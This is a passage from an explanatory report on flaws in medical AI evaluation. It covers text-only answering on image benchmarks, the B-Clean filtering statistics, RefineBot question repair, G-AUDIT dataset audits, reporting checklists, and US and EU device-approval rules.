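| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
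| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that answers given without images had distorted the original rankings. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and only second and third place swapped. GPT-5.1 fell behind Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and moved ahead of it by about 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, and gaps that small could easily be luck. GPT-5.1's loss of an eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is stronger evidence of distortion.

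Even that result is a little doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro hardly changed when questions were deleted, so it must also have scored about 68% on the deleted questions. Those should have been easier for it, since it had answered two thirds of them without the images. This may be because the original and filtered scores come from different versions of the test. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, published versions with four and ten options, and GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options and 54.0% with ten.

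### How much B-Clean deletes by luck

B-Clean deletes many questions even if they contain no cues. A model that guesses at random on a five-option question is wrong 80% of the time. Three such models, guessing independently, are all wrong on 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the questions, so B-Clean would delete the other 49% because at least one model guessed correctly.

The exact random-guessing score depends on the number of answer options. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports five options for MedXpertQA-MM. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) gives a random-guessing score of 22.0% for its benchmark, which fits a mixture of four and five options. Asadi and colleagues describe their version of MMMU-Pro as having four.

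| Benchmark | Options | Deleted if three models guess at random | Deleted by B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | Four or five | About 52% | 77.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Five | 49% | 74.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | Four | 58% | 75.3% |

The models clearly did better than guessing, but a deleted question isn't necessarily flawed. On MicroVQA, the models answered 44%, 45% and 32% of the questions correctly without images. If each model's correct answers had been spread randomly across the questions, B-Clean would have deleted 79% of them, only slightly more than it actually did. A fixed group of questions that revealed their answers would have produced much more overlap between the models. Many of the questions seem instead to have given each model a modest advantage. The models overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where the same calculation gives deletion rates of 82% and 85%.

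The benchmark also shrinks with each model added to the comparison. Ten models guessing at random would remove 89% of the questions in a five-option test. Zuo and colleagues had already cut MedXpertQA-MM from 10,868 image questions to about 2,000, through difficulty filtering and expert review, before Asadi and colleagues used it. The 514 questions left after B-Clean are less than 5% of the original collection.

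### Scores below chance

GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA is 37 correct answers out of 240. Random guessing would get about 48 if all the remaining questions had five options, and more if some had four. It would score this low roughly once in 20 times, so the result isn't strong evidence on its own. But deleting the questions that models can guess tends to push scores below chance, as it probably did in MedQA-MM.

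Suppose a model can answer 15% of the questions by reading the image, and otherwise gives the answer it would have given without the image. If 20% of those fallback answers are right, it scores 15 + 0.2 × 85 = 32% on an ordinary five-option test. B-Clean removes every question where the fallback answer is right, so the same model scores 15% on the remaining questions. Its ability hasn't changed, but a model that can't read the images should no longer be expected to score 20%.

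Filtering also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of MicroVQA's questions had faulty keys and the filter kept them all, they would make up almost 9% of the filtered test.

Language researchers had similar trouble with filtering several years earlier. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models, one at a time, to remove easy questions from four language tests. With one of the strongest models as the filter, no model scored above 45% on a test where most had scored between 80% and 90%. The models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and those built from the same base as the filter did especially badly. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the remaining questions.

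Asadi and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They warn that B-Clean scores are relative to the models in the comparison, and advise against treating them as absolute or comparing them with the score of a model that wasn't used in the filtering. That model would have an unfair advantage, because the test would still include the questions it can guess.

Repeating each question several times can prevent most deletions caused by lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues put each question to four text-only models ten times, and deleted it only if at least three models were right more than half the time. Independent random guesses would meet that condition on about 3 questions in 100,000. However, the filter deleted too few questions, and newer models could still answer nearly half of the remaining ones without the images.

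Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting the difference between a model's scores with and without images, which may be better than deleting questions. It takes little effort, keeps every question and allows new models to be added later, but it has the same limits as any test that removes the images.

### Repairing questions and keeping them private

Wang and colleagues argue that medical questions are too scarce to delete in bulk, so they edited many of theirs to remove cues. MicroVQA shows that repairing questions can take a lot of work and that the repairs can quickly go out of date.

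Twelve biologists wrote the original MicroVQA questions, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. When Burgess and colleagues had a language model turn these questions into multiple-choice ones in the usual way, GPT-4o answered 93% correctly without the images. The researchers therefore improved the format and then built RefineBot to repair the questions. One model answers a question and describes its strategy, a second rewrites the question and its wrong options so that this strategy fails, and a third checks that the meaning is unchanged.

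RefineBot's rewriting of the questions cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 46.8%. The accuracy of o1, which wasn't used in the rewriting, fell from 81.6% to 52.8%. The models used in the rewriting and their smaller siblings mostly lost more than the others, so repairing questions can also distort comparisons between models somewhat. The biologists then spent about five minutes checking each question. The 1,042 questions took about 600 hours to write and another 90 to check. Less than a year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer 45% of them without images. It may have found cues that the older models missed or seen the questions in training.

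Statistics can reduce the number of questions experts must check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns in many models' answers to flag suspicious questions. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*. This method should work better for wrong answer keys than for answer cues. A question with a cue may show no unusual pattern, because stronger models still get it right more often.

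Asadi and colleagues want benchmarks to be private or regularly renewed, since public questions eventually end up in training data. Keeping questions private prevents this leakage, provided developers don't obtain them when a tester sends them to a commercial model, but it doesn't remove cues in the text that give away the answer. The text-only model also came first on ReXVQA's private test set, because those questions came from the same process as the public ones it had trained on. A private test therefore also needs different question writers from the public set.

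When test questions are kept private, outside researchers can't check them for faults and have to trust whoever runs the test. Renewing a test every year means paying people to write new questions each time, and scores may fall from one year to the next only because the new questions are harder.

Rewriting old questions takes less work, and Zuo and colleagues did this to make leaked questions harder to recognise. But *CleanScore* (2026), which describes a way to audit benchmarks for leakage, warns that comparing results on a question and its rewrite shows only part of the effect of leakage. For instance, if the answer options stay the same, a model that has memorised the correct one can still pick it.

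### Building and auditing datasets

For image classifiers, balancing ill and healthy patients within each hospital makes the dataset smaller. To give Hospital B in the two-hospital example the same 40% rate of illness as Hospital A, a developer would have to keep all 20 of B's ill patients and only 30 of its 980 healthy ones, discarding 95% of B's images. The rule "everyone from A is ill" would then have an AUC of 0.5.

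Balancing a dataset on one attribute does not balance the others. Even when all the images come from one hospital, its wards and emergency department can have different scanners, and most patients with a collapsed lung will still have chest drains. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore suggests comparing many recorded features. For example, every age group should have the same mix of slide scanners, although the mix of diagnoses may legitimately differ.

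An audit can look for such links before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Data AUDIT* (2023) found nearly invisible artefacts that its developers had planted in images. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues presented a later version, G-AUDIT, in the preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). More than a year later, in July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported that the study was out in *npj Digital Medicine*. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described the tool, which comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

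G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute *A*, such as age or camera, two scores. Its *utility* is how much it reveals about the diagnosis *Y*:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is uncertainty, as in the calculation of what a model loses by ignoring the image. Its *detectability* is how much a network can recover about the attribute from the image alone. The researchers train a network to produce a guess Â and calculate I(A; Â). Both scores are scaled so that 1 means perfect prediction. When the disease affects how the image looks, they train separate networks for ill and healthy patients, so that a network can't work out the attribute by recognising the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high.

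They tried this on 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can reveal the camera or the clinic. The network could recover the original height even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate how much harm a utility as small as 0.05 could do, they added an artificial mark to the images with about the same link to the diagnosis, trained a classifier, and reversed the link in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was fully visible and the link was completely reversed.

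Both news reports use rulers, which one clinic often placed next to suspicious moles, as an example of a shortcut. But rulers were not among the attributes in the preprint's skin audit, and G-AUDIT can only assess what someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically detect risks such as chest drains, but it can do so only if the dataset lists which patients have one. An expert also has to decide whether a flagged attribute is a shortcut or proper evidence, and the audit doesn't show that any particular model will use it.

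The audit takes a moderate amount of computing. The auditor trains several networks for each attribute, but only once per dataset, and can mostly reuse their predictions for a new diagnosis. Recording the attributes is likely to take more work. Software can help with some of the recording. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of checking tools developed and tested on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries.

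### Reporting guidelines

Journals often ask researchers to complete a checklist so that readers can judge a study. The three most relevant here are CLAIM, updated in 2024, for AI in medical imaging; TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome; and STARD-AI, from 2025, for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

Under CLAIM, researchers report where their data came from and how the images were made, and describe the patients in each part of the dataset. They also state whether the training and test sets share patients, describe any external test and analyse the model's errors. Full reporting would have exposed the COVID-19 studies that compared adults with small children or took ill and healthy patients from separate collections. Error analysis might also have revealed the chest-drain problem, which a radiologist found by looking through a network's mistakes.

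TRIPOD+AI covers differences between the development and test data, and performance across hospitals and important patient groups. It is the most useful of the three for missing images, because researchers have to explain how users should detect and handle poor or unavailable input. STARD-AI adds items about the dataset, the AI system and possible bias to an older checklist for diagnostic tests. Its items on missing data concern gaps in the study's own results, so they wouldn't reveal how a model behaves when a hospital loses a scan.

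None of the three checklists includes an item for a text-only control or an image-swap test. Researchers could follow them carefully in a study of ReXVQA and never discover that a model can get the top score on the benchmark without X-rays. The checklists also wouldn't have led anyone to match hip fracture patients on order priority or scanner model.

More fundamentally, these rules cover how a study is described, so a researcher can comply by admitting that there was no external test. That admission is useful, but it takes much less work than running the missing test and doesn't improve the model. *State of abdominal CT datasets* reports that there is no established quality checklist for public training datasets, so it uses one with seven categories of bias, adapted from tools made for prediction models and study reports.

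### Device approval in the US and the EU

Regulators can require experiments as well as descriptions. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one of them, companies should keep training and test data independent, and consider whether patients, image acquisition or sites link the two. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends test data that represent the intended patients, with separate results for relevant groups. Neither document is binding, but for software that moves urgent scans up the queue, an FDA rule requires companies to warn users about situations where the software may fail, such as poor image quality.

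These expectations make it harder to get approval with a test like those in many early COVID-19 papers, but they don't reliably catch software that detects a collapsed lung by recognizing the chest drain used to treat it. A test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain may accurately represent the hospital's patients without representing the untreated patients the software is supposed to help. A reviewer who asked for separate results for patients without drains would see the problem.

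In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended. Manufacturers must also reduce the risks from a single fault in their software, a requirement that should cover a failed image upload. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. Developers must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and setting, and must examine the data for biases that could harm health. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The European Commission has since proposed delaying these duties and loosening them for medical devices.

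In principle, European law requires manufacturers to prevent mirages after a failed upload, but it leaves the choice of test largely to technical standards and the manufacturer. Neither the American documents nor the European laws specifically require a company to submit requests without images and count the invented reports, or to run text-only controls or image swaps. A reviewer who doesn't know about mirages could therefore approve a product that produces them.

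General-purpose chatbots may avoid this review entirely, because regulation depends on the purpose for which a company offers its product. Most of the models that described X-rays they had not been given were general-purpose chatbots. People can ask these chatbots about a scan even if the developer never offered them for diagnosis.

Stricter testing that requires cases from more hospitals takes time, and small companies will find it harder to pay for. Testing a product without images costs almost nothing by comparison, so there is little excuse for leaving that test out.

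Approval also doesn't prove that a device improves patients' health. Most AI devices in the US go through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route usually doesn't require a trial that measures patients' health.

### Matching the test to the claim

Developers can make several claims about the same model, and each needs its own evidence. Tests of how a model handles missing images should use the finished product, because the surrounding software may add a line stating that an image is attached. They should include requests with no image, as well as blank and wrong images like those Ahmed and colleagues used. They also need enough requests to detect rare failures. If no invented reports appear in 300 independent tests, the true rate of invented reports could still be as high as 1%.

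| Claim | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| The model is accurate | New patients, with results for each hospital, compared with a baseline that gets only the text or the patient's records |
| It uses the image | Image swaps with checked answers; to claim that it uses the disease, also matched cases or edits that change only the disease |
| It works at new hospitals | External tests at several hospitals with the threshold fixed in advance, and separate results for untreated patients |
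| It is safe when an image is missing | Requests to the finished product with no image, a blank image and another patient's image, plus the rate of false refusals on correct images |
| It benefits patients | A prospective trial comparing care with and without the model, measuring patients' health or a treatment delay known to affect it |
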